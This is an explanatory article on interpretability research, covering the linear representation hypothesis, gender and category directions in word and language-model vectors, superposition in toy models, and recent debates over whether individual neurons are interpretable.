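Averaging over several pairs reduces this kind of noise. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) used word2vec vectors trained on news articles and computed the differences between the vectors in ten pairs, such as she–he, woman–man and daughter–son. A single direction accounted for most of the variation in these differences. When they projected occupations onto it, "homemaker" and "nurse" fell near the female end and "maestro" near the male end, although none of these words is male or female by definition.

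They then removed the direction from words that should be neutral. If *g* is the gender direction with length one, the new vector is:

new vector = old vector − (old vector · *g*) × *g*

If *g* is (0, 1, 0) and "nurse" is (1, 2, 3), removing the component of "nurse" along *g* gives (1, 0, 3), whose projection onto *g* is zero. The share of automatically generated analogies that crowd workers judged stereotyped fell from 19% to 6%.

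Gonen and Goldberg (2019) showed in *Lipstick on a Pig* that much of the gender information remained after the removal. They took the 500 words that had leaned furthest towards each gender beforehand and grouped their new vectors into two clusters by distance. The clusters matched the original leaning for about 92% of the words. A classifier trained on 1,000 words also predicted the original leaning of 4,000 others with 89% accuracy. The vector for "nurse", for example, no longer projects onto the gender direction, but it is still close to the vectors for other stereotypically female occupations.

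A direction that works well for reading a feature may therefore not capture everything the vectors encode about it. The remaining information could lie along other directions, so this doesn't refute the linear hypothesis. But it does count against assuming that there is a single gender direction, or that removing one direction removes a concept.

### Three meanings of a linear concept

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, formalized the king–queen idea for modern language models. Their account concerns the last step of such a model, when it has turned the text so far into a context vector and has an output vector for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The probability of a token is proportional to *e* raised to the dot product of its output vector and the context vector.

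Park and colleagues treat a concept as something that can change while everything else stays the same. They specify each concept with counterfactual pairs, such as king–queen and man–woman for the change from male to female. Two concepts are "causally separable" if they can vary independently. Gender and the choice between English and French are separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" all exist. The change from English to French is not separable from the change from English to Russian, because one word can't undergo both.

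They distinguish three things that people mean by calling a concept linear:

- **Subspace:** the differences between the output vectors in all the counterfactual pairs point the same way.
- **Measurement:** a weighted sum of the context vector gives the odds of one value of the concept over the other.
- **Intervention:** adding a vector to the context vector changes this concept and leaves separable ones alone.

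The subspace sense leads to the measurement sense in one step. Dividing the probability of "queen" by that of "king" and taking the logarithm gives:

log(P(queen) ÷ P(king)) = context vector · (queen − king)

If queen − king points along the gender direction, the dot product of the context vector with that direction determines these odds, up to a scaling factor that depends on the pair. Park and colleagues point out that a direction found from counterfactual pairs leaves out coincidental correlations that an ordinary linear probe might learn. For example, if French texts were mostly about men, a probe for gender might also learn to detect French.

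Intervening on a concept requires a different vector. Suppose the output vectors change by (1, 0) from male to female and by (1, 1) from English to French. Adding a vector to the context changes each concept's log-odds by the dot product of that vector with the concept's direction. Adding (1, 0) therefore raises the log-odds of both female over male and French over English by 1. Adding (1, −1) raises the gender log-odds by 1 and leaves the language log-odds unchanged. The steering vector for gender must be at right angles to the language direction, just as the probe vector for fast had to be at right angles to the lethal direction.

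### Choosing how to measure angles

Park and colleagues connect the two kinds of vector by replacing the dot product. An inner product is any rule that, like the dot product, takes two vectors and returns a number from which we can define lengths and angles. They look for a "causal" inner product, one that makes separable concepts perpendicular. In the example with gender and French, this rule works:

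⟨*u*, *v*⟩ = *u*₁*v*₁ − *u*₁*v*₂ − *u*₂*v*₁ + 2*u*₂*v*₂

The new inner product of (1, 0) and (1, 1) is 1 − 1 − 0 + 0 = 0, so the two directions are perpendicular under this rule, although the ordinary dot product puts them at 45 degrees. The new inner product of (1, 0) with any vector *v* is *v*₁ − *v*₂, which is the ordinary dot product of *v* with (1, −1). The rule therefore converts the gender direction into its steering vector, and it converts the French direction into its steering vector in the same way.

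As with word vectors, compensating changes of coordinates leave every probability the same. Training depends only on those probabilities, so it doesn't single out the angles given by the ordinary dot product.

To estimate a causal inner product, Park and colleagues assume that if you pick a word at random from the vocabulary, knowing whether it is French gives you almost no information about whether it is male or female. A family of inner products fits this assumption, and they choose the simplest, which amounts to whitening the output vectors and then taking the ordinary dot product.

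They tested the account on the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2, using 27 concepts. For each concept, they averaged the differences from all the word pairs but one and projected the remaining pair's difference onto that average. For 26 concepts, these differences aligned with the average substantially better than differences between random words. The exception was the relation between a thing and one of its parts. Twenty-two of the concepts came from BATS, on which GloVe had scored below 30%, but the two results come from different models and different tests, and beating random pairs is much easier than landing closest to the right word.

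Most concepts were nearly perpendicular under the new inner product, and those that overlapped were usually related, such as pairs of languages. The direction from French to Spanish also distinguished French from Spanish Wikipedia text, while the direction from male to female did not. When the model was given the prompt "Long live the", its most likely next word was "king". As Park and colleagues added more of the female steering vector, "queen" became the most likely word and "king" dropped out of the top five.

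The account covers only concepts that have suitable word pairs. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) gives truthfulness as an example of a concept that lacks such pairs, and notes that a single pair can reflect several concepts.

Yao and colleagues generalize the point about angles by arguing that a claim about linear representation should state which changes of coordinates leave the representation essentially the same. Mathematicians call a suitable collection of reversible changes a group and its effect on the vectors a group action, which explains the paper's title. Any reversible linear transformation, even with a constant shift, keeps parallel steps parallel, but generally only rotations, reflections and uniform scaling preserve angles.

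In the analogy test, if we double the second coordinate of every word in the table above, the cosine with the target becomes 0.90 for "king" and stays at 0.94 for "queen", so "queen" is now the nearest word even if "king" is not excluded. Doubling the coordinate doesn't change whether the two steps are exactly parallel, and a model could compensate for it in its other weights. Parallel steps can therefore be a property of the model, while the nearest word may depend on the choice of coordinates.

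How freely vectors can be changed without affecting the model's output depends on where they are in the network. Attention, the part of a transformer that brings in information from other words, compares "query" vectors with "key" vectors. In the standard form, a change to the keys can undo any reversible linear change to the queries, so Yao and colleagues conclude that ordinary angles between directions there aren't properties of the model. The same change has no effect on the residual stream. However, according to a theorem summarized in *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), if one model has a given linear property, then under certain conditions every model with the same output probabilities has it too.

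### Animal, mammal and dog

Unlike gender, which has two opposite values, being an animal has no natural opposite. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) extended the account to such categories. It starts from the idea that pushing a model towards "animal" should make animal words more likely without changing the relative odds of "dog" and "cat". This is possible only if "dog" and "cat" have the same dot product with the animal direction. In the ideal case, all animal words have the same positive dot product with that direction, and all other words have a dot product of zero.

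That common value gives the animal direction a definite length, making it a vector that can be added to others. Pushing towards "animal" should also not change the odds between mammals and birds, so the animal vector must be perpendicular to the difference between the mammal and bird vectors. By a similar argument, the vector for what distinguishes mammals from other animals must be perpendicular to the animal vector.

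For example, let animal be (3, 0, 0), mammal (3, 2, 0) and bird (3, 0, 2). Mammal is animal plus (0, 2, 0), and the added part is perpendicular to animal. Mammal and bird are not perpendicular to each other because both contain the animal vector, and their cosine is 9 ÷ 13, or about 0.69. A tiger would be the sum of the animal vector, a vector for mammals and a vector for whatever distinguishes tigers from other mammals. A model could then represent what kind of animal a tiger is separately from its stripes and its danger, although the third vector would still be specific to tigers.

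Park and colleagues tested this on the output vectors of Gemma-2B, using WordNet, a database that arranges English words into categories and subcategories. They kept 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories with at least 50 words each. For the nouns, they estimated each category's vector from 70% of its words. The remaining words had projections close to the predicted value, and random words had projections close to zero. When they shuffled the output vectors among the words, the remaining words' projections also fell to about zero, so the category vectors did capture something that the members share.

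They also added the direction from plant to animal to the context vector. The log-odds of animal words over plant words rose by 5.1 on average, which multiplies the odds by about 170. The log-odds of reptiles over mammals changed by only −0.06 on average, but with a standard deviation of 1.2, so the odds for individual pairs often rose or fell by a factor of about three. At this last step of the model, the change in log-odds is the dot product of the added vector with the difference between two output vectors. This change is the same for every context, so the experiment checks the vectors' geometry more than it independently tests the model's behaviour.

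### The objection from high dimensions

The right angles between levels are the most striking and most disputed prediction. In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues argue that these right angles would appear almost regardless of what a model had learned. In a space with *n* dimensions, the cosine between two random directions averages zero and has a standard deviation of 1/√*n*. Gemma-2B's vectors have 2,048 coordinates, so the standard deviation is about 0.022, and two random directions are typically within a degree or two of perpendicular.

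Whitening strengthens the effect. Suppose it makes three word vectors exactly perpendicular, say (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). We can invent an arbitrary category that contains all three words and represent it by the average of their vectors, (⅓, ⅓, ⅓). Subtracting the category from the first word leaves (⅔, −⅓, −⅓), whose dot product with the category is zero. The right angle predicted for a hierarchy therefore appears even though the category has no meaning. Gemma has far more words than dimensions, so whitening can't make them all exactly perpendicular, but Golechha and colleagues expect most to be close.

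The critique repeated the original analysis with other lists of words. The directions for joy and sadness were nearly perpendicular, although one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions. *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, an earlier version of the critique, reports similar results for meaningless categories, including one that contained "ocean", "microscope", "tiger", "pasta" and "umbrella". Random output vectors from an untrained model also gave similar results.

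The conference version of Park and colleagues' paper includes two controls for this problem. In one, they replaced each category's parent with a random category, and the right angle disappeared. Lee and colleagues explain that this control is weak because the subtraction removes the right angle whatever the model has learned. If "mammal" and a random category are perpendicular and equally long, subtracting the random category from "mammal" gives a vector whose cosine with the random category is about −0.71.

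The other control is better because it accounts for the overlap between categories. A parent category contains all its child's words, which can produce a right angle even after shuffling, as with the invented category. Park and colleagues therefore estimated each vector from a separate random 70% of the category's words. The cosine stayed near zero with the real vectors but moved to about −0.2 with shuffled vectors, nearly ten times the standard deviation for random directions.

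The objection shows that a right angle alone isn't evidence of meaning. But it doesn't explain why a category's vector also picks out words that the researchers left out when computing it, or why related categories such as mammal and bird resemble each other in the real vectors but not in the shuffled ones. The evidence that categories have directions is therefore stronger than the evidence for a special geometry between those directions. In the theory of Garg and colleagues, features can be readable even when their representation vectors overlap heavily, so readability doesn't imply right angles either.

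### Hierarchies in the middle of a model

Park and colleagues' two accounts cover only a model's last step and require concepts that fit into a single token. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) looked at earlier layers and at names longer than one token. They used four models from the Llama and Qwen families and hierarchies of places, people, organizations, organisms and research topics.

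For each kind of relation, researchers fitted a linear map from the activation vector of a child, such as "Tokyo", to the later activation vector of its parent, "Japan". They then ran the map backwards to get a direction for "part of Japan" among the child vectors. To identify a child's parent, they chose the direction with the largest dot product with the child's vector. To steer the model, they subtracted the real parent's direction from the child's vector, added another parent's direction, and checked which of the two parents the model then preferred.

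On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the reading was right 75% of the time and the steering worked 56% of the time. Steering with random directions of the same length worked 0.14% of the time. But accurate reading didn't guarantee successful steering. For organisms in the largest Qwen model, the reading was right 80% of the time in a comparison across models, but steering worked 12% of the time.

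Some edits also changed the region and continent. When Sakata and colleagues moved the Israeli city of Tiberias to Morocco, the model also ranked Northern Africa above Western Asia and Africa above Asia. Among places where all three levels should have changed, the country changed in 30% of cases, the region in 56% and the continent in 63%. Since the continent changed more often than the country, the changes of continent can't all have resulted from a change of country. The edit may have moved the place towards Africa in general, but sometimes too weakly to change the country.

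Which directions were useful also depended on the domain. Directions fitted to one domain often still helped to read parents in another, but they worked much less well for steering. This suggests that the models don't have the single direction for "one level up" that a simple reading of the analogy result might imply.

### Concepts as lists of attributes

*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026) defines concepts by their attributes. This accommodates properties such as flight, which some birds, bats and insects share and which has no place in a category tree. Each attribute has a direction and a threshold, and a thing has the attribute if its projection onto that direction exceeds the threshold. A concept is the region of the space where all its attributes hold. "Bird" might require feathers, eggs and flight, and "eagle" might add hunting, so the eagle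 region lies inside the bird region. The regions form a lattice, a structure in which any two concepts have a most specific concept that covers both and a most general one that falls under both.

Xiong asked GPT-4o to list attributes for concepts from WordNet and to judge which concepts had them. For animals, the directions and thresholds reproduced these judgments with an F1 score of 83% on Gemma-7B, compared with 45% for random directions. F1 combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of actual positives found. Xiong also compared the concepts' attribute scores to predict which concepts are subcategories of others, with an F1 of up to 77% for animals.

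The evidence for combining concepts is less convincing. For "dog" and "wolf", the method returned "predator", "animal" and "canine" as concepts that cover both, which is sensible. For concepts that fall under both, it returned "hound", "puppy" and "terrier", which are dogs but not wolves. The scoring formula may be partly responsible. Something that is both a dog and a wolf should have the attributes of each, but the formula takes the lower of the two scores for every attribute, which mostly keeps the attributes that dogs and wolves share.

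The lattice hypothesis is also a claim about reading features from a vector, and it doesn't require a concept's vector to be the sum of its attribute vectors. If we take it as an account of what concepts are, and "striped" is one of the thresholds for "tiger", then a tiger without stripes also falls outside the tiger region.

### Why training might produce directions

One explanation starts from the training objective. Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, attribute linear structure to next-word prediction and to the solutions that gradient descent tends to find. (Gradient descent is the standard training procedure, which repeatedly adjusts the weights by small amounts to reduce the error.)

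A simplified version of the argument uses the equation for log-odds given earlier. Suppose that in any given context, the log-odds of a female word over the matching male word are the same whether the words are royal or not. A model that predicts the probabilities correctly must then give queen − king and woman − man the same dot product with every context vector. If the context vectors vary in enough directions, the two differences must be the same vector. Real text meets these conditions only roughly, and the argument, like Park and colleagues' account, covers only the last step of the model.

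Another explanation starts from the text that word2vec and GloVe learn from, specifically how often words occur near each other compared with chance. Suppose being royal makes a word 20 times as likely to occur near "throne", whether the word is male or female, and being female makes it three times as likely to occur near "dress", whether the word is royal or not. Taking logarithms turns these multiplications into additions, so the row of log-ratios for "queen" differs from the row for "king" exactly as "woman" differs from "man". According to Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Korchinski and colleagues develop this kind of argument. Attributes that vary continuously, such as the season of a month, give curves instead.

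Nava and Wyart extend the explanation to hierarchies. They found that words closer together in WordNet tend to occur together more often. Consider "flower", "tree", "bird" and "fish", and suppose that each word has a score of 1 with itself, 0.5 with the other word in its group and 0.2 with words in the other group:

| | Flower | Tree | Bird | Fish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flower | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
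| Tree | 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Bird | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Fish | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |

Splitting such a table into its main patterns, called eigenvectors, gives an approximation of word2vec's vectors. Each pattern has a strength, called its eigenvalue. The strongest pattern, at 1.9, gives all four words the same value. The next, at 1.1, gives plants and animals opposite signs. The weakest two, at 0.5 each, separate flower from tree and bird from fish. Different patterns correspond to perpendicular directions in the word vectors, so the broad distinction between plants and animals is perpendicular to the finer ones.

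Nava and Wyart prove that the same order, from broad to fine, holds for larger regular trees if co-occurrence falls steadily with distance. They found this order in word2vec and in the output vectors of Gemma-2B. Random vectors would often be at right angles too, but there is no reason to expect their broadest distinctions to account for the most variation. The order is therefore better evidence than the right angles that the geometry reflects the meanings of words. The proof also implies that a model could have this geometry without any special mechanism for handling categories.

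If co-occurrence produces linear structure, relations that are common in the training text should be more linear than rare ones. Merullo and colleagues tested this in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025), the source of the contrast between capitals and chief executives. They checked whether a single linear map could turn a model's representation of a relation's subject, such as a country, into its representation of the object, such as the capital. This is a looser requirement than adding the same vector to every subject, because a map can also rotate and stretch the vectors. In the OLMo 7B model, a good linear map consistently appeared once a relation's subjects and objects had occurred together about 1,000 times on average in the training data. In GPT-J, the figure was about 2,000.

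Frequency may not be the whole explanation, since the models also answered questions more accurately when the relation was more linear. If a model has no linear map for companies and chief executives, it may store those facts in a nonlinear form, or it may have barely learned them. Only a relation that a model has learned well but doesn't represent linearly would count clearly against the strong form of the hypothesis.

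## The neuron that responds to cat faces and car fronts

Researchers don't expect a single coordinate of a word vector to mean anything, but they once hoped to understand image classifiers one neuron at a time. Much of that work concerned InceptionV1, a 2014 network that sorts photographs into categories. Many neurons in its early layers have clear roles, such as detecting curves, but a deeper neuron, 4e:55, responds strongly to both cat faces and car fronts.

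Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) made this neuron famous in *Zoom In*, and it became the standard example of a polysemantic neuron, one that responds to several apparently unrelated things. Cats and cars might share some property that people overlook, such as sleekness. *What are polysemantic neurons*, an introductory article, explains that a neuron for sleekness should also respond to snakes and ferrets. According to the article, researchers generated many images that activate the neuron strongly, looked for other sleek things, and found only cats and cars.

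*Zoom In* also described a circuit, meaning a group of neurons and the connections between them. InceptionV1 had a feature for cars, and in the next layer its signal seemed to spread into neurons that detected dogs. Olah and colleagues concluded that the network was storing "car" as a pattern across the dog neurons, from which later neurons could recover it. This was the original example of superposition. Dogs and cars seldom appear in the same photograph, so the two uses of these neurons would rarely interfere.

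*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains that polysemanticity is an observation about what activates a neuron, while superposition is one of several possible explanations for it. Polysemanticity can also occur without superposition. For example, a layer with two neurons might represent only two features, with fast along (0.71, 0.71) and lethal along (0.71, −0.71). The layer has enough dimensions to keep these directions at right angles, but both neurons still respond to both features.

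If superposition is common, inspecting neurons one by one will miss many features. In the original interpretation of the circuit, "car" was a direction in the layer's activation space that didn't match any single neuron. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) reached a similar view of language models in *Towards Monosemanticity*, judging that neurons are not a natural unit for human understanding. Many researchers therefore turned to sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that learn a list of directions from a model's activations.

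### Storing five features in two dimensions

Elhage and colleagues wanted to know whether training really produces superposition. Nobody knows the true features of a real network, so they invented some. Their toy model receives a list *x* of feature strengths. Each strength is 0 with probability *S* and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1, so a higher *S* makes the features sparser. The model compresses the list into a shorter vector and then tries to reconstruct it:

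compressed vector = *Wx*

reconstruction = ReLU(*WᵀWx* + *b*)

Each column of the weight matrix *W* is the direction of one feature, so *Wx* is a sum of strengths times directions, as in the equation for the linear representation hypothesis. Multiplying by *Wᵀ* projects the compressed vector onto each direction. The model then adds a constant from *b* to each projection, and ReLU sets negative results to zero. Training adjusts *W* and *b* to minimize the squared errors, weighted by each feature's importance.

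Without ReLU, the model never stored more features than it had dimensions, however sparse the features were. It kept the most important ones and dropped the rest. With ReLU, it did the same as long as the features were often active. As they became sparser, it began to store extra features, at first in pairs pointing in exactly opposite directions. Such a pair fits two features into one dimension by storing them as +1 and −1, but if both are fully active, they cancel and the model detects neither. The switch from dropping a feature to storing it this way was abrupt and depended on how sparse and important the feature was.

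When Elhage and colleagues gave the model two dimensions and five equally important features, each active on 5% of inputs, the directions formed a regular pentagon. Suppose the features are fast, woolly, lethal, aquatic and nocturnal, in that order around the pentagon, with each direction of length one. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and have a dot product of 0.31. All other pairs are 144 degrees apart and have a dot product of −0.81. An animal that is fully fast and has none of the other features therefore has a projection of 1 on fast, 0.31 on woolly and nocturnal, and −0.81 on lethal and aquatic.

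ReLU removes the two negative readings. Adding a constant of −0.31 brings the false readings for woolly and nocturnal down to zero and leaves 0.69 of the true reading for fast. Without ReLU, no constant could remove both the 0.31 and −0.81 readings, which is why the purely linear model gained nothing from the extra features.

Trained models partly make up for the lost 0.31 by lengthening the vectors. If every vector has a length of 1.20 and the constant is −0.45, the model outputs 1 for a lone feature at full strength. Weaker features still come out too low. A feature at half strength comes out at 0.28, and one below 0.31 comes out at 0.

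### When two features are active at once

The pentagon works well for one feature at a time. With two, the result depends on which two they are. This table uses vectors of length one and a constant of −0.31:

| Active at full strength | Fast | Woolly | Lethal | Aquatic | Nocturnal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fast and woolly | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fast and lethal | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

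Fast and woolly are neighbours, so each raises the other's reading by 0.31, which exactly offsets the constant. When the input is a fast, lethal tiger, those two features each lower the other's reading by 0.81, and both disappear. Woolly lies between them and gains 0.31 from each, so the model reconstructs the tiger as a slightly woolly animal.

No choice of probe vectors could fix this. The fast and lethal directions add up to a vector of length 0.62 that points exactly along the woolly direction, so the fast, lethal animal has the same vector as an animal whose only feature is 0.62 units of woolliness.

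Sparsity makes such collisions rare. If each of the five features is active on 5% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more are active together on 2.3% of inputs. If each is active on 1% of inputs, this falls to 0.1%, so features that are five times rarer collide about 23 times less often.

The arrangement of the directions also helps. In the toy model, features that tended to occur together pointed at right angles to each other if there was room, and otherwise ended up close together. Features that never occurred together tended to point in opposing directions. Speed and danger often go together in animals, so training would probably make them neighbours in the pentagon, where neighbouring features can be read correctly even when they occur together.

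Elhage and colleagues also trained versions with ReLU on the compressed layer, which turns its coordinates into neurons. Many features then had their own neuron, but more neurons became polysemantic as the features became sparser. In a version that had to compute 100 absolute values with 40 neurons, many neurons had one primary feature with a large weight and others with small weights. The primary feature would cause nearly all of such a neuron's strongest activations, while its weak activations would come from a mix of features. A researcher who looked only at the strong activations might conclude that the neuron had a single role.

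### How many dimensions linear reading needs

Real networks have thousands of dimensions, which leaves room for a huge number of directions nearly at right angles to one another. The theory of Garg and colleagues also explains why a weighted sum needs more dimensions than other decoders. If any decoding method is allowed, *m* features with at most *k* active at once need only a number of dimensions proportional to *k* × log(*m*/*k*). This is a classic result from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. The decoder searches for the set of strengths with the smallest total that would produce the observed vector. In the pentagon, it would get the tiger wrong by choosing 0.62 units of woolly over one unit each of fast and lethal, but with enough dimensions the set with the smallest total is always the right one.

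A weighted sum can't search in this way, so its errors add up. Every other active feature contributes a little to the reading, depending on how far its representation vector overlaps with the probe vector. To keep the total error below a tolerance ε on every input, including the worst one, it suffices to keep each overlap below ε/*k*. Among *m* random directions in *d* dimensions, the largest overlaps are around √(log *m* / *d*). Setting this equal to ε/*k* and solving for *d* gives:

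*d* ≈ *k*² × log *m* / ε²

Garg and colleagues also proved that no arrangement can do much better than random directions. In the table of dot products between every probe vector and every representation vector, the values should be near 1 on the diagonal, where each probe meets its own feature, and near 0 everywhere else. If there are too many features for *d* coordinates, some values off the diagonal have to be large. This also applies to every sizeable subset of the features. A counting argument then shows that at least one probe overlaps noticeably with 2*k* other features. At least *k* of these overlaps have the same sign, so an input containing exactly those *k* features pushes the probe's reading beyond the tolerance. The minimum number of dimensions is therefore roughly (*k*² / log *k*) × log(*m*/*k*), which is close to the number random directions need.

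Adding a bias and a ReLU after the weighted sum, as in an ordinary neuron, doesn't fix the reading, because neither step reverses the order of two numbers. If the weighted sum is higher for a harmless animal than for a lethal one, the ReLU's output can't be higher for the lethal one.

Even so, when *k* is fixed, the number of features a network can store and read linearly grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so superposition is possible on a very large scale. But the next layer has a limited number of neurons and can take only that many weighted sums. Garg and colleagues point out that it therefore can't be reading all those features one by one.

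The worst input may also be very unusual. In *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, Vompa (2026) shows that the number of dimensions only needs to be proportional to *k* × log *m* if a linear reading has to work with high probability, rather than always, on any given combination of features. Overlaps between random directions are negative as often as positive, so they mostly cancel, and the sum of *k* of them typically grows like √*k* instead of *k*.

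Suppose a model has a million features, ten of them active, and the allowed error is 0.5. Garg and colleagues' argument implies that about 26,000 random dimensions give a 99% chance that the readings work for every possible combination. Vompa's formula implies that about 1,500 give a 99% chance that they work for a given combination. The weaker guarantee may not be enough for a model that has to handle odd combinations, such as Vompa's example, "Christmas in July". A transformer might also decode nonlinearly over several layers, which could let it store features too densely for any linear probe to read.

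### A second look at the car and the dogs

This mathematics shows that superposition could work, but not that it explains the original examples. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argues that it doesn't, and that both the cat–car neuron and the car-to-dog circuit were misread. Cammarata co-wrote *Zoom In* and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire.

Superposition requires that a car signal enter dog neurons and that some later neuron take a weighted sum of those neurons that picks out the car again. Cammarata found that "nothing reads that combination" and knows of no other published circuit that fits the description. In a Chinese news report on the essay, Gao Yunyi (2026) writes that the supposed dog neurons respond to symmetrical objects directly facing the camera, such as a car seen from the front, and that later circuits for both cars and dogs use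 this information.

Gao reports that neuron 4e:55 also detects V shapes. The pointed face of a fox, a flame and the V-shaped jets of water from a fireboat all activate it, while balls, wheels and round faces reduce its activation. The older method generated images that activated a neuron as strongly as possible. InceptionV1's training photographs contain many cats and dogs, and the generated images filled with whiskers and fur that had little to do with the neuron's role.

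This is the same kind of check as the search for snakes and ferrets, but with the opposite outcome. The new description is more convincing than "sleekness" because it covers what lowers the activation as well as what raises it. But someone chose it after looking at the images, so it still needs testing on new V shapes, especially ones that don't resemble animals or vehicles.

Cammarata's retrained networks are better evidence than either example. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of the original InceptionV1 were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. In the small ones, a single neuron responded to many kinds of car, while in the large ones different neurons responded to specific kinds. A shortage of neurons led to broader categories,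 not the mixtures of unrelated things we would expect from the toy model.

The result may not hold for language models. Elhage and colleagues expected superposition in these models because so many of their features are extremely rare. A language model may represent minor public figures who appear less than once in a million tokens, and giving each of them a neuron would be wasteful. An image classifier has less need for such rare features.

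### What a neuron adds to the residual stream

In a transformer, each neuron has one fixed vector. When the neuron is active, it adds this vector, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream. The contribution of a whole layer of neurons is:

(activation₁ × vector₁) + (activation₂ × vector₂) + (activation₃ × vector₃) + …

This has the same form as the equation for the linear representation hypothesis, and it is exact. It also holds for an untrained network with random weights, so it is not evidence for the hypothesis. The equation is informative only if its terms correspond to features. Both sides of the 2026 dispute can therefore accept that features are directions. They disagree about whether the important directions are the ones that neurons write or others that researchers need a second network to find.

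Many current models use neurons whose activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative. Such a neuron adds its vector when its activation is positive and subtracts it when negative, and the two signs can have different jobs. Cammarata calls the two signs the neuron's poles. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

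These figures are far higher than earlier ones. The median neuron in the small model Bricken and colleagues studied scored 0 out of 14 on their rating scale, and in an automated project that Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023, only about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by the most generous measure. Both the models and the tools have changed since then, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed to the difference.

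The 90% also depends on what counts as one job. One neuron in Cammarata's essay responds to the Titanic and, more weakly, to other voyages and steam engines. Another first detected the sound "iy", then came to detect "diy" during training, and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls this "recursive generalization" and compares it to a branch growing smaller branches. Each extension makes sense given the previous one, even if the first and last things the neuron detects have nothing in common.

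Recursive generalization is a different account from superposition, which combines features because they seldom interfere. But the two are hard to tell apart by looking at a finished neuron. Gao's illustration of recursive generalization runs from rapeseed flowers to yellow things, round things, dogs in flower fields and finally broccoli. If a chain that long counts as one job, almost any mixture of features could count as one too. Watching the neuron during training is a better test, because recursive generalization predicts that the links in the chain appear in order. Cammarata writes that this prediction has held up in every case examined so far.

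Others besides Cammarata have returned to neurons. In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons give as sparse a description of a model's computation as sparse autoencoders do. They measured activations at the neurons themselves instead of at the layer's output, whose coordinates are those of the residual stream and so have no special meaning. They then traced circuits directly through the neurons. The result removes one argument for training a sparse autoencoder, that describing the same behaviour would take far more neurons than autoencoder features, but it doesn't show that each neuron has a simple meaning.

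### Testing descriptions of neurons

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 10 November 2026) is the technical companion to Cammarata's essay. It studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Such models divide the neurons in each layer into groups called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of these groups. When the researchers set the weakest 92.2% of the experts' activations to zero at each step, the model's prediction error (its loss) rose by only 2.9%.

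They then examined what each neuron does when it is strongly active. For each strong activation, they traced which earlier neurons had driven it and which later neurons used its output, then grouped similar cases into "modes". Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect, but some were polysemantic. One, for example, mainly concerned Colorado but had a rare mode for tornadoes.

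AI agents wrote a description of each neuron, and another model used the description to predict the neuron's behaviour. This second model could tell text that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. When researchers removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with values predicted from the description, they repaired 73% of the damage that any such replacement could have repaired. The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

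The replacement test is the most demanding of these, because a vague description won't yield the right activation at each token. A judge given the description "places in the American West" would probably pass the detection test for a neuron that responds only to Colorado, because random text is an easy comparison. The results also provide little information about weak activations, which are the ones that mix features in the toy model. Tigges and colleagues show that a model can lose most of its weak activations with a modest average drop in performance, which is a reason to care less about them, but an average can hide large errors on a few unusual tokens.

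testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply from 14 November, raises a related problem. Interpretability is supposed to help predict how models will behave in unfamiliar situations, so the choice of test texts matters a great deal. The post suggests trying gibberish, malicious prompts, and patterns that the model can only learn from the prompt itself. A neuron whose description works well on ordinary text might behave differently on these.

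Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to the residual stream as well as what activates them. Their example is a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active for a password-cracking program and the author of the fourth Gospel. The inputs are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron makes the model more likely to write "John" (the program is called John the Ripper). An automated description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention the name.

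In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. The vectors also kept roughly the same meaning when the researchers moved them to other layers. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact.

Their 1% and Cammarata's 90% measure different things. The "John" neuron has two unrelated kinds of input and one output, so researchers can reasonably call it polysemantic or not, depending on whether they examine its inputs or its output. The output matters more for the claim that concepts are sums of feature directions, because it is the part that gets added. Judged by its output, "John" is one direction, which the network adds in either context.

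### Counting the neurons a model needs

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 28 November 2026) questioned the evidence for sparsity, which had come from a single model. The study measured how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep active on each token, keeping the allowed rise in prediction error at 2.9%. The models had 270 million to 35 billion parameters.

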